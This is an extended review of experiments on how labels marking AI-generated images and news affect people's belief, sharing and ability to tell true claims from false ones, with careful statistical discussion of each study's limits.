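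From 5 June to 15 July 2025, Simon and colleagues surveyed people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States about AI labels on news. Although 77% of respondents said they used news daily, only 19% said they saw AI labels daily, and 28% weekly. About 15% said they often or always suspected unlabelled use of AI in the news. The figure was 30% in Argentina and around 10% in Japan and the European countries.

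These figures depend on memory. Some people who report seeing no labels probably encountered few, while others probably overlooked them. The audits by Rijsbosch and colleagues and by Indicator found that platforms leave much AI content unlabelled, and some participants in the experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues missed a label on the only post they saw.

A label's design can make it almost inaccessible to blind and low-vision people. In *Signals of Provenance*, Ide and colleagues (2025) interviewed sighted, blind and low-vision users about the notices on AI-generated media. Five sighted participants used single-line labels and valued their simplicity. One preferred TikTok's single line to a fuller explanation that YouTube had placed in a video's description. None of the blind or low-vision participants used the single-line labels, which screen readers often failed to present in a meaningful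 context. Both groups had trouble finding hidden descriptions.

Some people noticed a label but misunderstood it. One of Ide and colleagues' participants thought that a notice meant the content had "been edited or messed with", but not necessarily that AI had generated it. With text, some readers have made the opposite mistake, assuming from a headline labelled "AI-generated" that AI wrote the entire article.

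Gamage and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Synthetic Content*, provide firmer evidence that people understand from labels that AI was involved. They randomly assigned 911 people to one of ten label designs or to no label. The designs differed in sentiment, colour and icons, position and level of detail. Labels made people more likely to believe that the content was AI-generated, a deepfake or edited with AI, while trust in the label itself varied with the design. But these three descriptions mean quite different things to the public, if the nine-term study's finding about "deepfake" is correct. People may therefore learn from a label that AI was involved without learning whether to expect a deception.

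More detail might help people understand labels, but the evidence is indirect. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) describes an experiment in which 105 people saw AI-generated images with basic, moderate or very detailed labels. They rated the more detailed labels as more transparent and were no less willing to engage with the images. But the ratings measure only how transparent a label seemed, and people can find a label transparent and still misunderstand what it says about the image.

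## Experiments comparing label wordings on misleading images

If people take "manipulated" as a sign of deception and "AI generated" as a description of method, the two labels should affect belief in a misleading image differently. Wittenberg and colleagues, who included Epstein and Rand from the nine-term study, tested this in two experiments in October and December 2023. They recruited 7,579 Americans from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and region.

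In both experiments, each participant saw one post. The researchers adapted the captions from the original posts, sometimes rewording them to make the claim clearer. One post claimed that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism, and another that Donald Trump had confronted police officers while under arrest in New York. Any label appeared as a small banner below the image.

Before rating their belief in the claim, participants answered unrelated questions. In October these were questions about mood and some short reasoning problems, and in December they were about personal values. The delay makes it less likely that participants were just repeating the label's words, but it was too brief to show whether the effect would last until the next day.

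### Four labels based on real ones

The first experiment used labels modelled on policy documents and notices already used on platforms. The table gives the change in belief compared with people who saw no label, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Label | How its text described the content | Change in belief (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| **"AI-Generated"** | "media that was generated using artificial intelligence" | −0.14 (−0.24 to −0.03) |
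| **"Artificial"** | "artificial content that has been edited or digitally altered" | about −0.20 |
| **"Manipulated"** | "media that was altered, manipulated, or fabricated" | −0.27 (−0.37 to −0.16) |
| **"False"** | "media that has been reviewed by independent fact-checkers" | −0.23 (−0.33 to −0.12) |

The figure for "Artificial" is an estimate from the average for all four labels, −0.21 SD, assuming that the groups were the same size.

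All four labels reliably lowered belief, but the differences between them are less certain. Belief was 0.13 SD lower with "Manipulated" than with "AI-Generated", but the confidence interval for that difference (0.02 to 0.24) only just excludes zero. Four labels allow six pairwise comparisons, and with that many, an interval will sometimes exclude zero by chance. The difference between "False" and "AI-Generated" was 0.09 SD, with an interval that includes zero, so those two labels may work equally well.

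"False" is the bluntest of the four labels, so it is a little surprising that it did not have the largest effect. Some participants may have distrusted fact-checkers, a problem Wittenberg and colleagues raised in their 2023 brief, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

The labels also differ in several ways. The text accompanying "Manipulated" listed three kinds of tampering and never mentioned AI, while "False" referred to an outside authority. The results therefore compare four complete labels that a platform might adopt, but cannot show how much of the effect comes from a particular word.

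### Separating the method from the warning

The second experiment, with 4,356 people and 29 posts, dealt with this problem by varying two parts of the label separately. The first part, about the process, described the image as "edited or digitally altered" or "generated using artificial intelligence", or was left out. The second part, a warning that the image "could mislead people", was either present or absent. This 3 × 2 design gave six combinations, including one with neither part, in which people saw the post without a label.

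Each part of the label appeared both with and without the other, so the researchers could estimate its average effect. On average, the statement about AI lowered belief by 0.18 SD, the statement about editing by 0.12 SD and the warning by 0.14 SD. All three effects were reliable.

| | Without the warning | With "could mislead people" |
|---|---|---|
| **No statement about method** | 0 (no label) | about −0.21 |
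| **"edited or digitally altered"** | about −0.17 | −0.28 |
| **"generated using artificial intelligence"** | about −0.23 | −0.34 |

Wittenberg and colleagues reported the figures for the two hybrid labels. The other three figures follow from the average effects and from how the parts combined.

The hybrids reduced belief the most. The average person who saw the hybrid with the statement about AI had a level of belief at about the 37th percentile of the unlabelled group, compared with about the 41st for the statement alone. The combined effect of the statement and the warning is unlikely to be clearly larger than the sum of their separate effects. That sum would have been a drop of 0.44 SD, but the actual drop was 0.10 SD smaller. The interval for this difference includes zero, so the effects may add up.

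The shortfall was clearer when participants rated the image itself. In the second experiment, they also rated how believable, accurate, authentic and manipulated it seemed, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a credibility score, which is close to perceived authenticity. The statement about AI lowered this score by about 0.33 SD on its own and by 0.38 SD when combined with the warning. The combined effect was 0.19 SD smaller than the sum of the two separate effects, and the interval for this difference excludes zero.

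A likely reason is that the two parts of the label give people much the same information. Someone who has just read that AI generated a picture of Trump's arrest already doubts it, so learning that it could mislead people adds little. The first part alone may also have led some participants to choose the lowest rating on the five-point scale, so the second part could not lower it further. The researchers did not test either explanation.

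The warning seems to have increased doubt about the claim (by 0.11 SD) more than doubt about the image (by 0.05 SD). This would make sense if it helped people go from doubting that the picture was real to doubting that the event happened. However, 0.11 SD is about the smallest difference between two labels that groups of this size can reliably detect, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to design a label.

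Together, the two experiments give little support to the idea that harm labels reduce belief more than process labels. In October, "Manipulated" reduced belief slightly more than "AI-Generated". In December, the warning alone reduced belief no more than the statement about AI alone, though "could mislead people" is a mild phrase and a harsher warning might have had a larger effect. The effect of mentioning AI was 0.14 SD in the first experiment and about 0.23 SD in the second, although the wording was almost the same. The sets of posts were different, and chance could account for much of the gap, so a platform should not give much weight to differences of a few hundredths of an SD between labels.

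### Belief, sharing and information

The "AI-Generated" label barely changed what people said they would do with a post. In the first experiment, it lowered the stated likelihood of sharing by 0.04 SD (interval −0.15 to 0.08). The average effect of all four labels was −0.15 SD, so the other three lowered it by an average of about 0.19 SD. In the second experiment, the statement about AI on its own lowered it by 0.07 SD, and the interval again included zero. Its effects on liking and commenting were just as small.

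The label could still reduce sharing, because both intervals include a drop of about 0.15 SD. The evidence that other wordings do better is also weaker than it first looks. It comes mainly from the first experiment, and many of the second experiment's engagement results were no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Forgetting the labels cannot explain why they changed belief more than sharing, since participants answered the sharing questions first, right after seeing the post. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that people also share posts because they find them entertaining or personally relevant. For example, someone who knows that a picture of Biden as a Buddhist is fake may find it just as funny as someone who doesn't.

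Whether this is a failure depends on the label's purpose. A label that informs viewers without affecting sharing meets the process goal, and artists who disclose their use of AI would welcome that result. It only partly meets the harm goal, because a person who doubts a post but shares it anyway still exposes others to it.

Labels also made people slightly less inclined to look for more information, by 0.11 SD in the first experiment and 0.08 SD in the second. This is weak evidence against the explanation that labels prompt people to think about truth, since people wondering whether a claim is true might be expected to check it. But people who have already decided that a post is fake have no reason to look further.

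At the end, participants who had seen a label rated how informative it was. They rated labels that mentioned AI as more helpful for understanding how the image was made. In the first experiment, they rated "AI-Generated" 0.38 SD higher than "False" on this measure, with "Manipulated" and "Artificial" in between. In the second, they rated the statement about AI 0.65 SD higher than the warning.

Participants' ratings of how well each label helped them judge whether the content was true are harder to explain. In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" scored 0.15 to 0.20 SD lower than the other three labels, as its wording would suggest. In the second, participants rated the statement about AI 0.21 SD more helpful than the warning. Perhaps "could mislead people" sounds empty without a reason, and the statement about AI gives people one they can use. Many participants felt they had learned something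 from a process label about whether the content was true.

### Better judgement or general doubt

Every image in both experiments was misleading, so the label that caused the most doubt ranked highest, and the results don't show whether a label improved people's judgement or just made them more doubtful in general. "Manipulated" might have scored slightly higher than "AI-Generated" because it made people more accurate or only because it alarmed them more. If a platform put the top-ranked label on every AI image, including the protest picture from Times Square, it could damage true beliefs more than a weaker label would.

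For ethical reasons, the researchers left out posts about active international conflicts, serious allegations of personal misconduct and anything they thought might be especially persuasive. The picture of Maduro's capture would probably have been excluded. Labels may work less well on posts like that, which people badly want to believe or cannot otherwise check.

### Label designs and levels of detail

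*Labeling Synthetic Content* tested ten labels that differed in both wording and appearance, whereas Wittenberg and colleagues varied only the wording. Participants recruited in August 2024 saw eight images styled as Facebook or Instagram posts, half about politics and half about entertainment. Four were AI-generated or AI-edited, such as Angela Merkel and Vladimir Putin dancing, and four were real, such as the same two leaders shaking hands. They rated how likely they were to believe that AI had created or significantly altered each image.

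The plainest wording, "Made with AI", had the largest effect. Placed at the bottom of the image, it raised the average rating on a five-point scale from 2.90 without a label to 3.50, a difference of 0.45 SD. The same words at the top with a diamond-shaped icon raised it by 0.42 SD. The red designs with alarming words such as "Deepfake" raised it by only 0.23 to 0.28 SD. Some participants complained that "deepfake" did not make clear whether AI was involved, and one called it "almost an outdated term". This fits the nine-term study, in which people connected "deepfake" with deception more than with AI.

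Participants gave the highest trust rating, 3.44 out of 5, to a detailed provenance record based on Content Credentials, the C2PA's display format. But this label was among the weaker designs at convincing them that AI was involved (0.27 SD). Some participants said it had so much text that it was easy to ignore, so people may trust a detailed label without taking in what it means.

Everyone who saw labels saw them on all eight images, including the four real photographs, so half the labels were wrong. The researchers combined the ratings for real and AI images, so a higher score shows that a label was persuasive, but not that it made anyone more accurate. The label with the highest score was also the most misleading on the real photographs. One participant wrote that the label they saw raised the possibility that "the photos I thought maybe weren't AI actually were AI".

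The results are also less precise than a sample of 911 might suggest, because each group had only about 80 people. The statistical tests treated each person's eight ratings as if they came from eight people, which makes differences look more certain than they are. The large gap between "Made with AI" and no label is probably real, but the exact order of the ten designs is doubtful. Gamage and colleagues found no effect on liking, commenting or sharing, which agrees with the result for "AI-Generated" above. But with so few people in the unlabelled group, they could easily have missed effects as large as those Wittenberg and colleagues found for other wordings.

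*Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* compared three labels with increasing amounts of detail. The participants, nearly all undergraduates, each saw six AI images. The basic label only identified the image as AI-generated. The moderate label added a short description of the content and the name of the AI model, and the most detailed label also added a warning that the image might not accurately represent real events.

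On five-point scales, the students rated the fullest label 0.70 points clearer than the basic one and 1.15 points more informative. The label did not reliably change how believable or how manipulated the images seemed to them. The subject of the image affected believability more, with students rating mountains, animals and portraits 0.45 points more believable than protests, police and robot troops, whatever the label.

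The fullest label, in effect a hybrid, did not lower believability, but this probably does not conflict with the results of Wittenberg and colleagues. Every AI image had at least a basic label, so the students' ratings measure only the effect of the extra text. In Wittenberg and colleagues' larger experiment, adding a warning to the statement about AI lowered belief in the claim by about 0.11 SD and the credibility of the image by even less, and 105 students are too few to detect a change of that size. The students' images also had no specific claim attached. The student study is better evidence that detail makes a label seem clearer, at least to students who must look at it, than that detail has no effect on belief.

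### Certain and uncertain labels

A platform could label content as possibly AI-generated when its detection software is unsure. In *The paradox of AI content labeling*, Gong, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how Chinese users react to clear and ambiguous labels. The clear label read "Content generated by AI", and the ambiguous one read "Suspected AI, please verify". In two experiments, 371 and 389 participants watched three short videos with one of these labels or none, in a setting that resembled Bilibili or Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

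The main outcome was avoidance, measured by agreement with statements such as "I will refuse to accept some similar content on social media". In the first experiment, average avoidance on a seven-point scale was 3.37 with no label, 3.67 with the clear label and 4.05 with the ambiguous one. The difference between the clear label and no label could be due to chance, but the ambiguous label reliably increased avoidance compared with both. In the second experiment, the ambiguous label again reliably increased avoidance compared with both, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, while the clear label again made no reliable difference.

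Gong and colleagues attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. In their account, viewers who see a realistic video with a notice that casts doubt on it cannot decide which to believe, so they scroll past to relieve the discomfort. In the second experiment, discomfort was highest with the ambiguous label, at 5.44 out of 7, compared with 4.16 for the clear label and 3.79 for no label. People who felt more discomfort also reported more avoidance. But the researchers varied only the labels and measured discomfort and avoidance after the videos, so some other reaction, such as annoyance at the platform, could have caused both.

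Annoyance is a serious possibility because the ambiguous label, unlike the clear one, expressed doubt and gave the viewer a task. "Possibly made with AI", with no request to verify anything, might have put off far fewer people.

The researchers advise platforms to show labels only when their software is confident enough for a definite statement. A higher cut-off would leave more AI content unlabelled, which avoidance scores do not capture. The ambiguous label also conveyed uncertainty well. In the first experiment, participants' average rating of how certain they were about the tool used to make the video was 5.60 with the clear label, 3.76 with the ambiguous one and 1.98 with none. Their certainty matched what the platform claimed to know, which is close to calibrated trust in the label. Participants in these experiments never rated whether a claim was true, so the avoidance scores do not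 show whether they disbelieved the videos.

In the second experiment, the researchers also varied whether the labelling matched how the video was made. Avoidance averaged 3.96 when it did not match and 3.31 when it did. Incorrect labelling may therefore also put people off, at least when they can recognise that it is wrong. The same might hold for still images, but these results come only from short videos, many of them about AI.

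### Giving a reason

*Perceived Legitimacy Matters* (Li and Lu, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,171 people that compared real photographs with AI-generated news images carrying different disclosures. The three disclosures were an explanation that the image protected victims' privacy, an explanation that it saved the newsroom money, and a simple disclaimer. People responded more favourably to the privacy explanation than to either of the others. However, AI images lowered trust in the news organisation compared with real photographs, whichever disclosure people saw.

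Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people doubt labelled stories because they see no good reason for real news to have an AI image. Protecting a victim's privacy is a good reason, and stating it might weaken the inference that the story is false. Li and Lu did not establish this, because they measured trust in the organisation and acceptance of AI in journalism. People can approve of a newsroom's motives and still wonder whether the event happened. If the privacy explanation became common, less scrupulous publishers could easily copy it.

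The drop in trust may not greatly change what readers do. In the larger experiment in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena and colleagues showed everyone the same article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image, which was labeled for some participants. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little. Afterwards, participants remembered the image's origin poorly, and many thought even the real photograph was AI-generated. A carefully worded reason can only help readers who notice it, and Li and Lu's results may depend on participants paying more attention to disclosures than ordinary readers do.

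### Credits for altered parts of an image

The labels discussed so far apply to an entire image, but people in focus groups wanted to know whether AI had made the whole image or changed only part of it. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a prototype that attaches the disclosure to the altered area. The person posting marks the area, names the technique and can explain its purpose. Viewers can open this record or switch to a version of the post that blurs the marked area and covers it with the explanation.

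In the test, 15 viewers looked at nine posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Three had fully generated images, three had partly altered ones and three had originals. Viewers rated their comfort with each disclosure and their trust that the image was authentic, both out of five. A fully generated picture of an airstrike, declared as AI by the person posting it, averaged 3.40 for comfort and 2.47 for trust. A declared picture of a world leader averaged 3.53 and 1.73. A photograph of graves that had only been enhanced with AI averaged 3.87 and 3.47.

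Viewers could therefore approve of a disclosure and still doubt the picture, which is what a good process label should allow. Most of them also said the information helped them decide how much to trust an image, and one was surprised to learn that AI could alter details in a real photograph. With only 15 participants, the study could find problems with the prototype but not measure an effect. No group saw the same posts with an ordinary "AI-generated" label, so the study also could not test whether marking the altered area works better.

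In the creators' side of the test, another 15 people posted the same three images with descriptions of how AI had been used, and some described it wrongly. For the fully generated airstrike, six marked nearly the whole image, three marked part of it and six marked nothing. One person chose "audio cleanup" as the technique for all three still images. Such mistakes matter more than they would with a simple label, because a viewer who sees one marked area will naturally assume the rest of the picture is a photograph.

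## An experiment with true and false claims and with labelling errors

An experiment has to include true claims to show whether a label improves people's judgement or only makes them more doubtful. Höltervennhoff and colleagues ran one in April 2025 with 1,354 people, about half from the United States and half from the EU. Each participant judged 24 posts, six for each combination of image (AI-generated or human-made) and claim (true or false).

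The researchers took the posts from fact-checking sites. One AI image falsely showed Disneyland flooded by Hurricane Milton. Another showed Paris streets full of rubbish, and its claim was true because the city's collectors had been on strike. A photograph of litter in Hyde Park came with a false claim that climate protesters had left it. A photograph of Kim Jong Un on a roller coaster with a British diplomat was real, and its claim was true.

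After viewing each post, participants answered a yes-or-no question about its claim, such as whether a Temu warehouse in China had caught fire, and said how sure they were. They were not asked whether the picture was real, so the survey measured belief in the claims rather than perceived authenticity.

The experiment randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. The first group saw no labels but read that some posts on the platform contained AI images. The second saw the label "AI-generated" on all 12 AI images and on none of the photographs. For the third, the labelling was wrong on a third of the posts, so some AI images had no label and some photographs had one. Both groups that saw labels read that the platform adds the label if an image "might be generated using AI".

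When the labels were correct, half of the labelled claims and half of the unlabelled claims were false, so the label could not help participants judge whether a claim was true.

### Measuring the ability to tell true from false

The researchers measured discernment with signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception that starts from two rates. The hit rate (H) is the share of true claims that people call true, and the false alarm rate (FA) is the share of false claims that they call true. Both rates are needed to measure discernment, because someone who calls every claim true scores 100% on both.

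Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime", combines them:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

The z function converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A person with 84% hits and 16% false alarms therefore has a d' of about 2. A person who answers "true" equally often for true and false claims has a d' of 0.

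| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' from these rates | Reported average d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No labels** | .43 | .28 | −0.176 + 0.583 = 0.407 | .47 |
| **Labels (both groups)** | .41 | .28 | −0.228 + 0.583 = 0.355 | .41 |

The last two columns differ because the researchers calculated d' for each person and then averaged the results, whereas the table's calculation averages people's rates first and then computes d'. The order matters because z is not a linear function of the rate. Suppose two people both have a hit rate of .43, but one has a false alarm rate of .10 and the other .46. Their average false alarm rate is .28, which gives a d' of 0.41. Their individual d' scores are about 1.11 and −0.08, which average 0.51. Rounding in the published rates is too small to explain the difference between the columns.

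By either calculation, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The evidence for this drop is weak. If labels made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in almost 5% of such experiments (p = .046). The result is much stronger evidence that labels do not improve discernment than that they reduce it.

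The rates imply that people were right about 57.5% of the time without labels and 56.5% with them, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Labels did not change people's confidence either, as Jonas Ricker, one of the researchers, noted in the Horst Görtz Institute for IT Security's *AI Labels in Practice*.

Signal detection also separates sensitivity from response bias, a general tendency to favour one answer. The usual measure is c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)], where zero means no bias and a positive score means a bias towards "false". The rates in the table give a c of about 0.38 without labels and 0.41 with them, and the planned analysis found no reliable change. Even without labels, participants rejected more than half of the true claims.

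Part of that doubt probably came from the task. The instructions told people to identify posts containing false claims, and the true stories were strange enough that fact-checkers had examined them. But this kind of doubt is common in misinformation research. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 67 papers which found that people were more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news.

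### Results for each combination

The overall averages hide larger changes that partly cancel out. The table shows how many people in 1,000 would judge a claim correctly.

| Image and claim | Without labels | With labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI image, false claim** | 821 | 849 | 28 more correct |
| **AI image, true claim** | about 450 | about 400 | about 50 fewer correct |
| **Human-made image, false claim** | about 720 | about 680 | about 40 fewer correct |
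| **Human-made image, true claim** | about 350 | about 360 | no reliable change |

The first row comes from accuracies of 82.1% and 84.9% in the paper. The other figures are estimates from the odds ratios in the paper's statistical model. These estimates describe a typical participant judging a typical post, so they do not average exactly to the hit and false alarm rates. The first three changes are statistically reliable, and the evidence for them is much stronger than the evidence for the drop in d'.

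People who saw labels rejected more of the false claims with AI images (first row), but they also rejected more of the true ones (second row). The formula gives a d' of about 0.8 both with and without labels, so people became more reluctant to believe posts with AI images but no better at telling true ones from false ones. If the experiment had tested only false claims, the label would have looked like a modest success.

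An unplanned analysis of response bias is consistent with this finding. With labels, people's bias towards answering "false" was stronger for posts with AI images and weaker for posts with photographs. The two shifts roughly offset each other, so overall bias barely changed.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues call this over-reliance on labels. The term fits the direction of the changes, but most participants did not take the label as proof that the claim was false. Without labels, 179 people in 1,000 would believe a false claim with an AI image, and labels changed only 28 of those people's answers. For true claims, labels changed about 50 answers out of 450.

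In this set of posts, any response to the label was a mistake, but participants could not have known that. In a feed where false claims are more common with AI images, a change of this size could be reasonable or even too small.

### Explanations that fit the results

Before collecting data, the researchers stated what each of two accounts predicted. The account that labels prompt people to think about truth failed, because sensitivity did not rise, either across all posts or on labelled posts alone.

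The verdict reading fit the results better. It predicts less belief in claims with AI images and more in claims with photographs, whether the claims are true or false. Three of these four changes occurred, but belief in true claims with photographs hardly changed.

Belief rose only for the false claims with photographs, which is the pattern expected from distraction. An implied truth effect should have raised belief in the true claims with photographs just as much.

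Distraction therefore fits the pattern slightly better, but the evidence is not conclusive. A rough calculation from the published test statistics suggests that belief in true claims with photographs could have risen by as much as three percentage points, close to the rise for false claims, without the survey reliably detecting it. Distraction alone also does not explain the lower belief in true claims with AI images, which requires another explanation, such as dislike of AI.

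General caution is a much worse explanation, because it cannot explain why belief in false claims with photographs rose. Dislike of AI alone cannot explain that rise either, though it could explain all the results for posts with AI images.

People may also have drawn a correct conclusion about the photograph and a wrong one about the claim. Viewers often suspect that real photographs are AI-generated. Adena and colleagues found that 47.2% of readers thought this of an uncredited news photograph, compared with 45.8% for an unlabelled AI image of the same scene. If labels lead people to assume that unlabelled pictures are real, the photograph of Hyde Park becomes better evidence that litter was left there, and a careless reader may also accept the claim about who left it. Testing this would require asking about the picture and the claim separately.

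An experiment could help distinguish between some of these explanations by telling half the participants that the label does not indicate whether a claim is true. This should reduce the extra belief in false claims with photographs if it came from misreading the label as a fact-check, but would probably make little difference if it came from distraction. Höltervennhoff and colleagues call for research on whether this kind of education prevents the side effects.

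### What labelling errors did

The third group saw labels that were often wrong. These participants believed more of the claims that came with AI images, whether true or false, than people who saw correct labels. They were therefore less accurate on the false claims and more accurate on the true ones.

Judging roughly from the model's odds ratios, correct labels seem to have produced about 45 more correct answers per 1,000 on false claims with AI images, but about 85 fewer on true claims with such images. Labelling errors removed most of both the benefit and the harm, leaving about 10 more correct answers per 1,000 on false claims and about 20 fewer on true ones.

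Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that where labels are present, people are more likely to believe false claims shown with unlabelled AI images. Their comparison does not quite establish this. The third group saw fewer labels on AI images, so its members would have believed more of those claims simply because they received fewer warnings, even if a missing label added no credibility. To show that it does, the researchers would need to compare the unlabelled AI images with the same images in the group that saw no labels.

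The rough figures do provide weak evidence of some added credibility. If the errors fell evenly across the four combinations, two-thirds of the AI images still had their labels, so about two-thirds of the effect should have remained, but much less did. People may instead have trusted the faulty labels less in general, but their answers about errors, described below, provide little evidence of this.

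Belief in claims with photographs was slightly lower in the third group, where some photographs were wrongly labelled, than in the group with correct labels. The researchers had predicted this, but chance could easily explain the difference. Only about a third of the photographs had a wrong label, so even a noticeable effect on those posts would look small when averaged with the rest. The result is therefore only weak evidence that an "AI-generated" label on a news agency's real photograph would not reduce belief in the claim it accompanies.

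#### Noticing errors and losing trust

After the main task, the survey told both label groups that such a system can make mistakes and asked whether they had noticed any.

| Impression | Correct labels | A third of posts mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| **Some AI images had no label** | 67.3% | 72% |
| **Some human-made images had an AI label** | 48.9% | 52.8% |

Everyone in the first column saw a labelling system that made no errors, yet two-thirds thought it had missed AI images and nearly half thought it had falsely labelled photographs. The researchers acknowledge that the question was suggestive, but it was equally suggestive for both groups. Mislabelling a third of the posts raised suspicion by only four or five percentage points, so people's impressions of accuracy depended very little on how accurate the labels were.

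This is far from calibrated trust in the label. Ordinary viewers might give a platform no credit for halving its error rate, and few might complain about poor labels until a journalist or an angry photographer published an example.

Most participants expected users to lose trust in the system after learning of errors, even rare ones. This was a prediction about other people's reactions, and the survey did not measure whether anyone lost trust after seeing a mistake. When asked which error was worse, 47.5% said both were equally bad, 33.6% chose unlabelled AI images and 17.4% chose wrongly labelled photographs.

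Like the team's focus groups, the survey participants still favoured labels. Of the 897 people in the two label groups, 75.7% wanted labels on real platforms and 13.5% did not. About 58% thought the labels had influenced their answers at least a little. They may well have believed the labels helped them, although on average the labels did not make their answers more accurate.

Platforms could warn people that AI labels are sometimes wrong. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes an experiment to test the effect of such a warning. All respondents imagine a platform that labels AI content automatically, and some also learn that it misses some AI content and wrongly labels some human work. Everyone then rates the accuracy and trustworthiness of the same four posts, and says whether AI made them and whether they would share or verify them. If the warning made people rely less on labels when judging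 claims, labels would do less to lower belief in true posts, but probably also less to lower belief in false ones.

### How far the results apply

The experiment tested only the words "AI-generated", so it cannot show whether "manipulated" would have reduced belief in true claims more, or whether a label such as "AI image, claim not checked" would have reduced it less.

The four combinations were also equally common, unlike in any real feed, and the balance of benefit and harm depends heavily on the mix. In a feed where AI images appear only with false claims because no reputable publisher uses them, labels would produce about 28 more correct answers per 1,000 judgements of AI fakes and about 40 fewer per 1,000 judgements of misused photographs. Labels would then reduce the total number of mistakes only if people saw at least 1.4 times as many AI fakes as misused photographs. If AI illustrations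 of true stories became common, the balance would be worse. This calculation gives every mistake equal weight, although believing in an invented attack may do far more harm than doubting a report about dolphins.

True claims with AI images were hard to find, so the researchers made them by rewriting captions. For example, they changed a post announcing a rare pink dolphin in the Philippines to say that people had spotted only 14 pink bottlenose dolphins since 1962. They then asked participants whether a pink species of dolphin exists, which differs slightly from the caption's claim. The researchers accept that their views may have shaped the new captions. They also could not rule out that some participants thought AI had written the captions, in which case the label would have cast doubt on the caption as well as the image.

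Each combination had only six posts. The statistical model allowed for some posts being more believable than others, but not for a label affecting some posts more than others. If the label worked very differently on the octopus and the Paris rubbish, its effect on new images is more uncertain than the reported tests imply. The effects were similar on both sides of the Atlantic. Two of the 12 effects that the researchers compared looked stronger in the American sample, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

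The participants were paid volunteers from an online panel who knew they were looking for false claims. People scrolling through a feed would probably notice fewer labels but might rely more on the ones they noticed. The experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

### Other image experiments

These results are hard to check against other experiments, because most test only one kind of claim. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, showed 1,018 Dutch participants AI images supporting false claims about climate change or immigration. The posts had an AI label, a fact-check label, a community note written by users, or no notice. Each notice named its source and said the post was misleading, so the AI label combined a disclosure with a warning.

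The three notices did not differ significantly in effectiveness overall. On immigration, community notes worked best, especially among people with strong anti-migrant views. But the experiment included no true claims, so Weikmann and colleagues could not tell whether those notes helped people recognise falsehoods or would have made them doubt accurate posts on immigration as well.

By contrast, Adena and colleagues tested no false content, because their only article was genuine. They also measured demand for the outlet and opinions of its quality, not belief in what the article reported.

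The best support for the drop in belief in true claims is that *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found it. Because two experiments found this side effect, it is better supported than the extra belief in false claims with photographs.

Drawing attention to the picture itself may work better than naming the tool that made it. In a preregistered experiment, *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* found that people believed false headlines more when the accompanying AI image looked realistic and seemed to offer strong evidence. It also found preliminary signs that paying attention to these properties selectively lowered belief in false headlines. That would improve discernment, which the "AI-generated" label did not do. A notice might therefore prompt readers to consider whether the picture proves the headline,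 which would apply equally to a photograph with a false caption.

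## Experiments on how labels change belief in unlabelled images

Platforms label only some AI images, so people who see AI labels often see unlabelled AI images in the same feed. The concern that labels make the unlabelled images more convincing comes from research by Pennycook and colleagues on the implied truth effect of fact-checkers' warnings. First Draft, a non-profit that worked on misinformation, asked in *There are lots of ways to label AI content* whether labelling some AI media would have an "implied un-manipulated effect" on the rest. Researchers now call it the implied authenticity effect when unlabelled images seem more like real records of events because other images carry AI labels.

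### Warnings on headlines

In the summer of 2017, Pennycook and colleagues asked 5,271 Americans to rate the accuracy of 24 headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Half were true stories from mainstream news outlets and half were fabricated. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either no warnings or the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election, on six of the 12 fabricated headlines. Half of the group shown warnings saw them on one set of six and half on the other, so the results did not depend on which headlines had the warning.

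The warning lowered a headline's rated accuracy by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.052). Headlines without a warning were rated 0.011 higher (0.005 to 0.018), and the increase was similar for true and false headlines. Both effects are small, perhaps because many people missed the warning or did not understand it.

Greater belief in headlines without a warning is a mistake only when those headlines are false. Because half of the false headlines carried the warning, average belief in false headlines still fell by about 0.011, while belief in true headlines rose by about the same amount. Participants therefore became slightly better at telling true headlines from false ones, even though they believed false headlines without a warning more.

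In February 2019, the researchers ran another experiment with 1,568 people who said they would share political content on social media. Each person saw 32 headlines, half of them false, and said whether they would consider sharing each one. The warning was much harder to miss this time, because the word "FALSE" was stamped in red across the picture on 12 of the 16 false headlines. A third group saw these stamps and also the word "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true headlines. The table shows how often people would consider sharing each kind of headline.

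| Headlines | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False, stamped "FALSE"** | n/a | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| **False, no stamp** | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| **True, no stamp** | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| **True, stamped "TRUE"** | n/a | n/a | 46.0% |
| **All true minus all false** | 11 points | 23 points | 26 points |

The last row is calculated from the others, weighting each percentage by the number of headlines it covers.

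When "FALSE" was the only stamp used, people were 6.4 percentage points more willing to share false headlines that didn't have it. Across true and false headlines, having no stamp in this group raised willingness to share about as much as a "TRUE" stamp did in the third group.

Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the implied truth effect, as the researchers' model had predicted. Participants' explanations also fit the model. With "FALSE" stamps alone, 38.3% said they thought the unstamped headlines had been checked and verified, compared with 16.0% with both stamps.

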